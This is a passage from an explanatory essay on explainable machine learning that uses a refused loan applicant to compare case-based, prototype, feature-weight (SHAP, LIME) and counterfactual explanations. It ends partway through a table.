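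Psychology doesn't supply a standard measure either. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman for the view that similarity has no single definition. It also cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who rejected distance as a model of similarity because people's judgments depend on context and can differ by direction. People may judge Anna to be more like Ben than Ben is like Anna, but the distance between them is the same both ways. Robert Nosofsky later showed that distances can match people's judgments very well if each feature is weighted to suit the context. For a lender, that context would include what Anna wants to know. Ben is the relevant case if she suspects that the lender singled her out, while Fay is more relevant if she wonders whether to wait and apply again.

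The Explanation Ontology includes similarity in its plain-English condition for a case-based explanation but not in its formal one. A program that relied on the formal condition could pick any earlier applicant whose result the lender had explained.

Even a very similar case can suggest a false reason. Ben's debts were half his yearly income, like Anna's, so his refusal seems to support the idea that she was refused for her debt-to-income ratio, which the formula never uses. Fay had the same ratio and got the loan, but Anna would have to see both cases to rule that reason out. Fay's case is also a useful contrast with Anna's because the two differ only in time in the job.

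### Cases that decide and cases found afterwards

A *nearest-neighbour* system decides by finding the most similar past case, or several of them, and giving the new applicant the same result. If Anna's lender worked this way, its choice of units would decide whether she got the loan. It would copy Ben's refusal if it measured money in tens of thousands of euros, but Fay's approval if it measured money in euros.

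In such a system, Ben's case is part of the cause of Anna's refusal. It meets Woodward's condition, because changing Ben's result in the file to "approved" would change hers too. If the lender uses the formula instead, it could delete Ben's file and Anna would still score 5. His case then shows that the lender treated someone like her the same way, but not why it refused either of them.

Chari and colleagues describe systems that reason from old cases or adapt the explanations given for them, so they seem to have had mainly nearest-neighbour systems in mind. But a lender using either kind of system could send Anna the same letter about a similar applicant, and she couldn't tell from it whether that applicant's case had influenced her refusal.

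### Prototypes and the cases they miss

If Anna wants to know how the lender treats applicants in general, it could show her a few typical ones, or prototypes. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argue that prototypes alone rarely give people an adequate picture of complex data. They add in their slides on the paper that people tend to over-generalise from examples. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore also picks out *criticisms*, cases that the prototypes represent badly.

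The method needs a measure of similarity, *k*. A common choice is

*k*(*x*, *x′*) = exp(−*γ* × squared distance between *x* and *x′*)

which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number *γ* sets how fast it falls. The program then judges a set of prototypes by its *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

MMD² = (average *k* among the prototypes) − 2 × (average *k* between prototypes and all cases) + (average *k* among all cases)

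A low value means that the prototypes are spread out much like the data. The middle term lowers the value when prototypes resemble many cases, and the first term raises it when prototypes resemble each other.

Suppose the lender has twenty past applicants in three groups. Nine have Anna's figures, nine earn €50,000 with no debts and five years in the job, and two have just started jobs at €20,000 and owe nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *k* be 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The average of *k* over all pairs of cases is then (81 + 81 + 4) / 400 = 0.415.

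The program starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the case that lowers MMD² the most. Choosing an applicant from either large group as the first prototype gives an MMD² of 1 − 0.9 + 0.415 = 0.515, while choosing one of the two newcomers would give 1.215. Adding a second prototype from the other large group then lowers MMD² to 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.415 = 0.015. This search may miss the best set, but for suitable choices of *k* it achieves at least 63% of the reduction that the best set would.

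To find criticisms, the program calculates for each case

witness(*x*) = (average *k* between *x* and all cases) − (average *k* between *x* and the prototypes)

and looks for values far from zero. For the eighteen applicants in the large groups the value is 9/20 − 1/2 = −0.05, and for the two newcomers it is 2/20 − 0 = 0.1, so a newcomer becomes the criticism. An extra term stops the program from choosing several criticisms that are much alike.

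Anna might well conclude from the two prototypes that the lender refuses people with debts and accepts people without them. The criticism corrects that conclusion, because the newcomer has no debts and the lender still refuses him for scoring 8.

A pilot study gives slight evidence that criticisms help people. Participants saw pictures of six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new picture belonged to. They got 87.5% right with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with random examples. They were faster with prototypes alone, taking about 62 seconds a question compared with 82 when they also had criticisms. But the paper reports only four participants, too few to show that criticisms add anything to prototypes. Jitkrittum (2017) also questions the sample size in journal-club slides about the paper.

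MMD-critic also describes the data and not the model, as *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) points out. The lender's prototypes would be the same people if its cut-off were 5 instead of 10, although it would then accept all twenty of them. To learn about the model, someone has to run it on the prototypes and criticisms and look at its outputs. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo suggested that future work could explore similarity measures that depend on the model.

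### "This looks like that"

Prototypes can also be part of the model itself. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built an image classifier called ProtoPNet that compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures it trained on. Rudin, the critic of post-hoc explanations, was one of the team. They trained it to recognise 200 species of bird, with ten prototypes for each species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

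1. A neural network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each square holds a list of numbers that describes one part of the picture.
2. The program compares every square with every prototype, which is a list of the same length. It converts the distance *d* between them into a similarity score, log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*)), where *ε* is a tiny number. The score is large when *d* is near zero and approaches zero as *d* grows.
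3. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the best-matching square.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights, adds them up for each species and chooses the species with the highest total.

In one example, the head of a bird scored 6.499 against the prototypical head of a red-bellied woodpecker, and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototypical wing. These scores went into the total that made the network choose that species. A user can see both pairs of pictures and a map of where each match occurred in the photograph.

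The training program first adjusts the neural network and the prototypes together, so that every picture has some part close to a prototype of its own species and no part close to a prototype of another species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest real piece of a training picture of the same species, so that a user can look at it. Finally, it adjusts the weights and pushes towards zero most of those that make resemblance to one species count as evidence against another.

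Chen, Li and colleagues stress that the network actually uses these comparisons to classify the bird, so it resembles the nearest-neighbour lender more than a lender that searches its files afterwards. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six networks.

But the distance in step 2 is between lists of numbers that a neural network produced, and nobody can say what most of those numbers stand for. This makes the problem of units harder than it was for Anna, who could find out that her lender measured money in euros.

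### Do people see the same resemblance?

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that showing people the matching pictures explains a decision only if parts that are similar in the network's representation also look alike to a person, and vice versa. They tested both directions.

They first added noise too faint for a person to notice to photographs that the network had classified correctly. They designed the noise to move a match to an obviously wrong place, such as from a bird's head to its stomach, so that the stomach matched a prototypical head. The network still classified the species correctly. On 200 photographs, they moved at least one of the five strongest matches 99.5% of the time with one version of the network and 93% with another.

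That required deliberate interference, but their other experiment used a fault that could arise by accident. They compressed the training pictures of half the species as low-quality JPEGs, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources, and trained new networks. Test pictures of those species looked almost the same to people with or without compression, but similarity scores dropped sharply without it. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from about 81% to between 45% and 50% when all its pictures were uncompressed. The networks had learned to rely on traces of compression, but the explanations showed one bird's head next to another, so a user would naturally have assumed that the match was based on the heads.

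*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured the gap between networks' similarity scores and people's ratings. Its 19 online studies, with 950 participants, covered ProtoPNet, a related network called ProtoTree that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and two methods that use heat maps. For ProtoTree, the correlation between scores and ratings was 0.06, which is almost no relationship. There was no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either.

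The explanations also persuaded people when the network was wrong. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations believed 73.2% of its correct answers and 53.6% of its wrong ones. When they had to pick the correct answer from four, each with its explanation, they were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. One post-hoc heat-map method reached 71.2%. The methods are only loosely comparable, because the team had to simplify the prototype explanations heavily to make them manageable. Participants also didn't see the species names, so a bird expert using the real system might do better.

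### What researchers have repaired

Hoffmann and colleagues tried two remedies. Training the network on pictures with added noise cut the success rate of the stomach trick from 99.5% to 34% in one version, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing random training pictures from every species worked much better against the JPEG problem. Accuracy was then 75% to 78% with or without compression, though the similarity scores still shifted somewhat.

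A model that resists noise doesn't necessarily judge images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four image models on pictures designed to make other models disagree. On average, the models' either-or judgments matched people's for only 65% to 72% of these pictures.

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on networks of this kind and found many partial fixes. Some networks show several pictures for each prototype so that users can work out what the pictures have in common. One separates colour from shape and texture to show whether a match was due to colour. Others let people remove misleading prototypes. But the review concludes that the gap between how the networks measure similarity and how people judge it remains unresolved, and that researchers don't agree on how to measure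 the quality of the explanations.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with pieces of car photographs. The classifier still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. Its new explanations accurately described the network's calculations but looked absurd.

Newer designs have made some progress. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports a network whose prototypes look more like the picture in question, according to two automatic measures that approximate human perception. Its developers didn't ask people, though they acknowledge that would have been the ideal test. *Aligned Machine* (2026) could make such tests easier because it collects similarity judgments from the public to compare with those of models.

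Prototypes have still helped people find some faults. Elhadri and colleagues describe a network for skin lesions that had learned to treat coloured patches in the photographs as a sign that a lesion was benign. The patches appeared in its prototypes, so a doctor could see the mistake. Prototypes seem to work best for faults that people can see, unlike the JPEG traces, which were nearly invisible.

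### Similar cases and legal precedents

Lawyers also argue from earlier cases, but unlike Ben's case, a precedent can bind later decisions. In common-law countries, a court generally has to follow what a higher court decided on the same point, unless it can show that the two cases differ in a way that matters. The higher court also gives reasons for its decision, which help later courts decide which similarities count.

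Ben's case is not a binding precedent, and his file contains three figures and a result but no reasons. If the lender lowered its cut-off to 5, it could accept Anna without having to explain why it had refused Ben. Anna also cannot demand a loan on the grounds that Fay got one. A nearest-neighbour system does use past cases to decide new ones, but it judges similarity by a distance measure that somebody chose, without reasons for which similarities should count.

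Ben's refusal doesn't imply Anna's, because the lender might have refused him for owing more than she does. A better case would be someone with an advantage over Anna on every feature. Suppose the lender had refused an applicant who earned €32,000, owed €14,000 and had been in the job for two years, with a score of 12.8 − 8.4 + 4 = 8.4. Anyone who knows that the formula is monotonic can conclude that the lender must refuse Anna too.

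Lawyers call this an argument *a fortiori*, meaning that if the stronger application failed, the weaker one must fail too. But with money measured in tens of thousands, this applicant is 1.3 away from Anna and 0.3 away from Ben. A program that searches for the most similar case would therefore show her Ben's, even though his refusal proves less than Anna's.

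## Statistics and feature weights

One earlier case proves little, so the lender might prefer to give Anna numbers that summarize many cases. It could quote a frequency, such as "30 in 100 people with scores like yours defaulted." Or it could give her *feature weights*, which measure how much each feature raised or lowered her score. People call both statistical, but unlike a frequency, feature weights describe the model rather than borrowers.

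### How often people like Anna default

The lender can know how often people who score 5 default only if it once lent to them. Suppose it did, before it introduced the formula, and suppose Anna is a nurse. She then belongs to several groups in the old records, with different default rates:

| Group of past borrowers | Defaults per 100 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 |
| Scores between 4 and 6 | 30 |
| Anna's income and debts | 25 |
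| Less than two years in the job | 15 |
| Nurses with Anna's income and debts | 8 |

All of these rates could be true at once, and the records don't show which one is Anna's. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Narrow groups contain few people, so the natural answer, using the narrowest group she belongs to, can give an unstable rate. The rate for nurses might rest on one default among twelve loans, and a second default would have doubled it. Under Salmon's theory, the lender would keep dividing the groups until no further fact about a borrower changed the rate, but it would run out of borrowers long before that. The lender can quote whichever rate suits it, which here is 30.

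The problem is much smaller if the lender only wants to defend its policy. It applies the cut-off to scores, so the relevant default rate is the one among people with similar scores. Suppose the lender earns €10 on every €100 that is repaid and loses €40 on every €100 that goes into default. Lending to people who score around 5 would then bring in 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, a loss of €5 per €100, while lending to borrowers in general would earn €5, so the lender has a good reason to refuse people with low scores.

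But the sentence about 30 in 100 doesn't explain how Anna came to score 5. Someone who earns €12,500, owes nothing and started work last week also scores 5. The lender could send him the same sentence, even though debt had nothing to do with his refusal.

### Weights need a baseline

The trace of Anna's score contains one set of feature weights: +12 for income, −9 for debt and +2 for years in the job. They measure her against an applicant with no income, no debts and no time in the job, who would score 0. The case or group used for comparison is called the *baseline*. This one is an odd choice because it makes Anna's income look like a strength, although she earns less than most people who get the loan.

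For a linear formula like the lender's, any other baseline takes one subtraction per feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the rule as

weight of a feature = its coefficient × (the applicant's value − the baseline's value)

Anna's income therefore has a weight of 4 × (3 − 3.5) = −2 when she is compared with an average applicant who earns €35,000. The table gives her weights against that applicant and against two applicants who only just got the loan.

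| Baseline | Its income, debt and years | Its score | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | €35,000, €10,000, 4 | 16 | −2 | −3 | −6 |
| Just approved, new to the job | €40,000, €10,000, 0 | 10 | −4 | −3 | +2 |
| Just approved, Anna's income | €30,000, €10,000, 2 | 10 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

Anna and the formula are the same in every row, and the three weights always add up to the gap between Anna's score of 5 and the baseline's score. But the main reason for her refusal changes from her short time in the job in the top row to her income in the middle row and her debt in the bottom row. The weight for her time in the job also changes sign.

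American lenders face this choice in practice, because Regulation B requires them to give refused applicants the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, allows a lender that uses a scoring system to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to either of these. This leaves a lot of room, since the two methods can differ as much as they do for Anna.

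If the lender compared Anna with all applicants, it would list her time in the job first. If it compared her with just-approved applicants who were new to their jobs, it would list income first and leave out her time in the job, since she has been in hers longer. A real group of just-approved applicants would include both kinds shown in the table. With equal numbers of each, Anna's weights would be −2, −3 and 0, and debt would come first.

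Anna might not be able to tell which comparison the lender had made. The CFPB commentary doesn't require lenders to name the comparison group, or to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. The commentary does require the reasons to be factors that the system scored, so a lender couldn't tell Anna that she was refused for renting if its system didn't score that.

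### Shapley values

Subtraction works for the lender's formula because the formula treats each feature separately. Suppose the lender takes a further six points from anyone who owes more than €12,000 and has been in their job for less than two years. Anna's score falls from 5 to −1. Neither her debt nor her short time in the job would have triggered the penalty alone, so it isn't obvious which of them the six-point loss should be attributed to.

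Most lenders' software would divide them using a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out what a group earns together among its members. Lundberg and Lee built their method, SHAP, on it. Start with the average applicant and change the features to Anna's values one at a time, noting how much the score moves at each step. The result for a feature depends on what has already changed, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, the weight of feature *i* is

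φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features. The term *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have Anna's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

For Anna's debt, there are four sets to consider:

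| Features already changed | Share of orders | Effect of then changing debt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | −3 |
| Income | 1/6 | −3 |
| Years in job | 1/6 | −9 |
| Income and years in job | 1/3 | −9 |

The weighted average for debt is −6. The same calculation gives −9 for years in the job and −2 for income, and 16 − 6 − 9 − 2 = −1, as it should. The calculation splits the six penalty points equally between debt and years in the job.

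Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a given way of treating missing features, only Shapley's formula meets three conditions. The weights must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. A missing feature must get a weight of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its weight must not fall. These are reasonable conditions for dividing up a score, but Anna may not want to divide it. The equal split doesn't show that either a slightly smaller debt or another year in the job would have spared her the whole penalty.

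How an explanation method handles missing features matters. Most models can't run if the applicant's debt is left blank, so the program has to fill something in. It can copy values from other applicants at random. Lundberg and Lee instead define SHAP using the model's average output among applicants who share the known features, although in practice they often approximate this average by treating the features as independent.

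The two options can give different weights to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the lender uses the original formula, and half the applicants rent and owe €15,000 while the other half own their homes and owe €5,000. With random copying, Anna's debt has a weight of −3 and renting has a weight of 0. With averages among similar applicants, each gets −1.5, because knowing that Anna rents is enough to predict her debt. The lender could then use a respectable method to name renting as a reason for her refusal, although its formula has no term for housing. The −1.5 correctly measures how much one learns about her score from hearing that she rents, but it is wrong as an account of what the formula did.

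### LIME's straight line

LIME, the method that students found slower to use than anchors, takes another route. It makes many variations on Anna's application and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, in which variations close to Anna count for more than distant ones, and reports the coefficients. As Lundberg and Lee write it, LIME picks the simple model *g* with the lowest value of

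L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the original model and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. The first term adds up the squared gaps between the two models' outputs, each multiplied by π, a number that shrinks as a variation gets further from Anna.

If LIME fitted its line directly to income, debt and years, it would recover the coefficients in the lender's original formula, 4, −6 and 2. These are slopes, which show how fast Anna's score would change if a feature changed, whereas Shapley values show how much each feature contributes to the difference between her score and a baseline. LIME gives income a positive number because more income helps, and SHAP gives it a negative one because Anna has less than average. Both are right, but a clerk who saw them side by side could easily think the methods contradicted each other.

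With the added penalty, the result depends on how wide a range counts as "close". If all the variations have more than €12,000 of debt and less than two years in the job, the penalty applies to all of them and the slope for debt stays at −6. If they range more widely, the penalty applies to only some of them and the fitted slope gets steeper. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers make such choices by rule of thumb. They also found the one choice of π for which the line fitted between the baseline and the applicant gives Shapley values, and a popular version of SHAP uses this method.

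### When methods and runs disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a refused loan for which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The data scientists mostly ignored the numerical values, which 24 of them considered incomparable between methods, and looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

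The researchers based six measures on these habits. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only those that also have the same rank in both, *sign agreement* only those with the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* only those with the same rank and sign. *Rank correlation* and *pairwise rank agreement* compare how the two explanations order any features the user cares about.

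The same method gives Anna one set of weights against the average applicant and another against the just-approved newcomer, and how well the two sets agree depends on the measure. Both list the same three features, so feature agreement is 1. Sign agreement is 2/3 because the weight on her time in the job changes sign. Rank agreement is 1/3 because only debt keeps its rank. The order is reversed, so rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value.

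Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on tables, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features instead of seven, and even more on text. But on photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

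The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, although generally no more than about neural networks. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, as with Anna's income, and not from mistakes. In an online study with 25 participants from universities and industry, 86% of responses came from people who either settled disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, about a quarter of respondents named unclear parameter choices, which include the baseline, as a difficulty.

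SHAP can also produce different weights when it is run again on the same decision. The number of sets in Shapley's formula doubles with every extra feature, from four per feature in Anna's case to more than 500 million per feature with 30 features. Programs therefore usually estimate the weights from a sample of sets and a sample of other applicants. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the same estimator repeatedly on the same model and the same case. In their opening example, a model rejects a credit applicant with high confidence. In one run, the top three features are the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they are savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

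That is an extreme case. With one type of neural network and 100 sampled borrowers as the baseline, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs on the German credit data and on a small diabetes dataset. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, it ranked first in only 70%, and two runs had different top features 42.9% of the time. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports almost identical SHAP results from run to run on a diabetes dataset and a dataset of customers who leave a company.

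The weights changed very little in these experiments, even when their order changed. When several features have nearly equal weights, a small error is enough to reorder them. A lender that sent Anna the numbers would do little harm, but one that sent only "the main reason" might name a feature that ranked first by chance. More computing would help and would probably be practical for a lender, since Hwang and colleagues report that one run took about 24 hours for 9,000 borrowers, or under ten seconds each.

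They warn against replacing the sampled borrowers with a few typical ones. This made the results much steadier, but it often gave a different top three features from the full data, and the lender would have changed the baseline without noticing.

Retraining a model can also change its feature weights. When two features rise and fall together, a model can often rely on either without losing accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In one of its tests, with 50 models trained on the same data using different random seeds, the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable. This instability matters to anyone who reads feature weights as facts about what makes people default, but less to Anna, because only one model refused her.

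### What the weights can't reveal

Anna can't infer from a weight of −3 for debt that paying some of it off would raise her score. It would under the lender's formula, but a neural network could give the same points as the formula for debts of €10,000 (−6) and €15,000 (−9), yet give −12 for €14,000. Compared with an applicant who owes €10,000, Anna's debt of €15,000 would still have a weight of −3. But paying off €1,000 would lower her score by three points, instead of raising it by 0.6 as it would under the formula.

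Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen for every question of this kind. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the weights add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the weight it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case.

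The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values further away than the changes in question. Second, the lender's possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with bends elsewhere. The second assumption holds for neural networks of reasonable size but not for linear models.

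The proof generalises the dip at €14,000. Pick any two ways the model might behave near Anna, for instance that paying off debt helps or that it hurts. By bending the model further away, one can build a model of each kind that gives her debt exactly the same weight. Suppose somebody has to tell from the weight alone which kind the lender has. Let *a* be her chance of being right about the worst model in which paying off debt helps, and *b* her chance with the worst model in which it hurts. Then

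a + b ≤ 1

and she could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives ½ + ½.

This result concerns the worst case, and feature weights might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether feature weights could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple slopes often did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and no method did well on images.

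The test of direction put SHAP at a disadvantage, however. It relied on reading a higher weight as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That reading fails even for Anna's formula, where her income has a weight of −2 although more income would help her. Integrated Gradients did better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum, where the reading makes more sense because nobody can fall below the baseline. So some of the failures in the experiments probably come from misreading the weights. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, since it covers every possible way of reading them.

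Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. For a model whose output can't change too quickly as its inputs change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would show whether any of ten features matters near a given case, with no false alarms and less than a 10% chance of missing one that does. Anna's question is easier to answer, because the lender could enter a debt of €14,000 and look at the score.

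Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, propose a weaker requirement for feature weights. Before Anna gets an explanation, she knows her own result and perhaps what type of model the lender uses, and many models fit what she knows. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of results for other applicants that was possible before. More exactly, for a large enough random sample of other applicants, there must be some chance that the models that fit the explanation can produce fewer patterns of results than the models that fit the decision alone.

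If Anna knows that the lender uses a linear formula, she can recover the whole formula from the weights −2, −3 and −6 and the average applicant's figures. For example, her income is 0.5 units below average and lowered her score by two points, so each unit of income is worth four points. But if she knows only that the lender uses a decision tree, which could be of any depth, the same weights are uninformative in this sense. SHAP's weights depend only on the average output and on the outputs for people who share at least one exact value with Anna. A deep enough tree can leave all of these unchanged and still give any results to a finite list of other applicants. This remains true for any finite number of explanations.

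SHAP becomes informative once the tree has a known maximum depth. The improvement can be very small, because the proof relies on looking at more cases than the tree can have leaves, and a tree with 20 levels can have over a million leaves. The same paper shows that, for trees of unlimited depth, anchors that allow any exceptions are uninformative, while rules without exceptions are informative. That counts in favour of the sufficient rules Anna could get from the lender's formula.

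The definition covers only conclusions that are certain. Anna would normally assume that a model that counted a debt of €15,000 against her would also count €16,000 against someone similar. She would usually be right, but the definition excludes inferences that are only probable. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future work, and say that explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. For cases where people need to rely on explanations, Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how complex or stable the model is. A lender could do this in one sentence by telling Anna that more debt never raises anyone's score.

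### The case for feature weights

Defenders of feature weights can accept all of these results and reply that a feature weight is the answer to a specific question, and that people get into trouble by using it to answer a different one. Shapley's formula gives exactly one answer once the model, the case, the baseline and the treatment of missing features are fixed. Hwang and colleagues agree, and treat the choice of baseline as part of what one is estimating, separate from sampling error. Two explanations with different baselines can differ without contradicting each other, just as a town can be 60 kilometres from Paris and 400 kilometres from Lyon.

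The reply works well if the lender states its choices. It could tell Anna, "Compared with our average applicant, who scored 16, you lost six points for your time in the job, three for your debts and two for your income." This is true, and Anna can check it. "The main reason was your time in the job" leaves out the comparison that makes it true. Most of the confusion in the interviews by Krishna and colleagues concerned rankings like this, given without the question they answer.

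A stated baseline can still be a poor one. The average applicant scored six points above the cut-off and Anna scored five below it, so those weights account for a gap of 11 points rather than the five she needed. If she wants to know why she missed the cut-off, the people who just reached it are a better comparison. But some of them had higher incomes and others had been in their jobs longer, and Shapley's formula doesn't determine which of them the lender should compare her with.

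## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Anna could settle the comparison herself by asking about a particular person. Cleo and Dev both got the loan:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | €30,000 | €15,000 | 1 | 12 − 9 + 2 = 5 | Refused |
| Cleo | €30,000 | €5,000 | 1 | 12 − 3 + 2 = 11 | Approved |
| Dev | €45,000 | €15,000 | 1 | 18 − 9 + 2 = 11 | Approved |

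If Anna asks why the lender refused her and not Cleo, the answer is her debt, since they have the same income and the same time in the job. If she asks why it refused her and not Dev, the answer is her income rather than her debt, because Dev owes exactly as much as she does. The two questions differ only in the *foil*, the alternative she has in mind.

A *contrastive explanation* answers "Why this rather than that?", where "that" is a particular alternative, called the foil. A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the output for the same case would have differed if the inputs had been different, as in "With an income of €42,500 you would have got the loan."

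### What the foil does

Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts from the fact that one event can need different explanations for different people. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why the famine is in India rather than in other countries. Khalifa's *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* quotes the 2004 wording of Lipton's *difference condition*, which requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q didn't happen. Anna's debt of €15,000 helped to cause her refusal. It explains why the lender refused her rather than Cleo, who has no debt of that size, but not why the lender refused her rather than Dev, who has one.

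The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a different test, which requires an explanation to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lipton objects that this is too easy to pass when P and Q could both have happened. Anna and Dev owe the same amount, but if the lender had refused Dev too, Anna's debt would not have been a cause of his refusal. Her debt would therefore pass Lewis's test as an explanation of why the lender refused her rather than Dev.

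Lipton admits that his condition is too simple. He doesn't settle how broadly a cause may be described. "Anna has debts" fails when she is compared with Cleo, who also has debts, but "Anna owes more than €6,667" succeeds. He also leaves open how to handle several differences when some work against each other. The newcomer who just got the loan with €40,000 of income and €10,000 of debt did better than Anna on both, but Anna has been in her job longer. Unlike the difference condition, feature weights put numbers on these differences.

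Khalifa suggests that a foil has to be something one could reasonably have expected in the circumstances, and compares a demand for explanation to a reproach, as when someone asks a flatmate why the dishes are still dirty. This fits Anna, who asks about Cleo because she thinks the lender should have treated them alike. She would be unlikely to ask why it preferred a millionaire. Khalifa also argues that a contrastive explanation need not cite a cause, using an example of Lipton's. If someone throws a bundle of spinning sticks into the air, at any moment more of them will be close to horizontal than close to vertical, because there are more ways for a stick to be horizontal, which is a fact of geometry and not a cause. Anyone who shares Buijsman's doubts about causes inside a mathematical model could accept explanations of this kind.

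Lipton thinks that a question comparing two people is often an indirect question about one of them. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we would ideally compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed well. We can't observe that world, so we use Jones as a stand-in. The lender doesn't need a stand-in because it can rerun Anna's own application with a debt of €5,000. The changed application would be identical to Cleo's, so the same letter could serve as either form of explanation.

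Miller, who reviewed the psychology of explanation, restated the difference condition in terms of *structural causal models*, which are sets of equations that show how each variable depends on others. He distinguishes two kinds of question. A *counterfactual question* contrasts what happened with something that didn't, as when Anna asks, "Why did you refuse me rather than accept me?" A *bi-factual question* contrasts two things that both happened, as when she asks, "Why did you refuse me but accept Cleo?" The answer to the bi-factual question is a pair of actual values, Anna's debt of €15,000 and Cleo's of €5,000. In the answer to the counterfactual question, one of the values is hypothetical, and somebody has to choose it.

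### Finding the smallest change

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without having to follow the model or see inside it. A counterfactual explanation, as they define it, gives the values that led to a score and a different set of values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the two sets differ as little as possible. The EU's Court of Justice has since mentioned this type of information as one possible way to explain a decision.

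Their program looks for an altered application *x′* by solving

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ* × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is Anna's real application, *f* is the model and *y′* is the result she wants, a score of 10. The squared bracket is the penalty for missing that score, and *d* is the distance between the altered application and the real one. The number *λ* sets how much a miss matters compared with staying close. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

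*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features. MADₖ, the *median absolute deviation*, is the typical gap between an applicant's value for feature *k* and the median value.

Anna is five points short. She could make them up with 5/4 = 1.25 units of income, 5/6 = 0.83 units less debt or 5/2 = 2.5 more years in her job. Suppose the typical deviation is €10,000 for income, €5,000 for debt and three years for time in the job, or else the same for money but only one year for time in the job:

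| Single change | Distance if time in job varies by 3 years | Distance if it varies by 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €42,500 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
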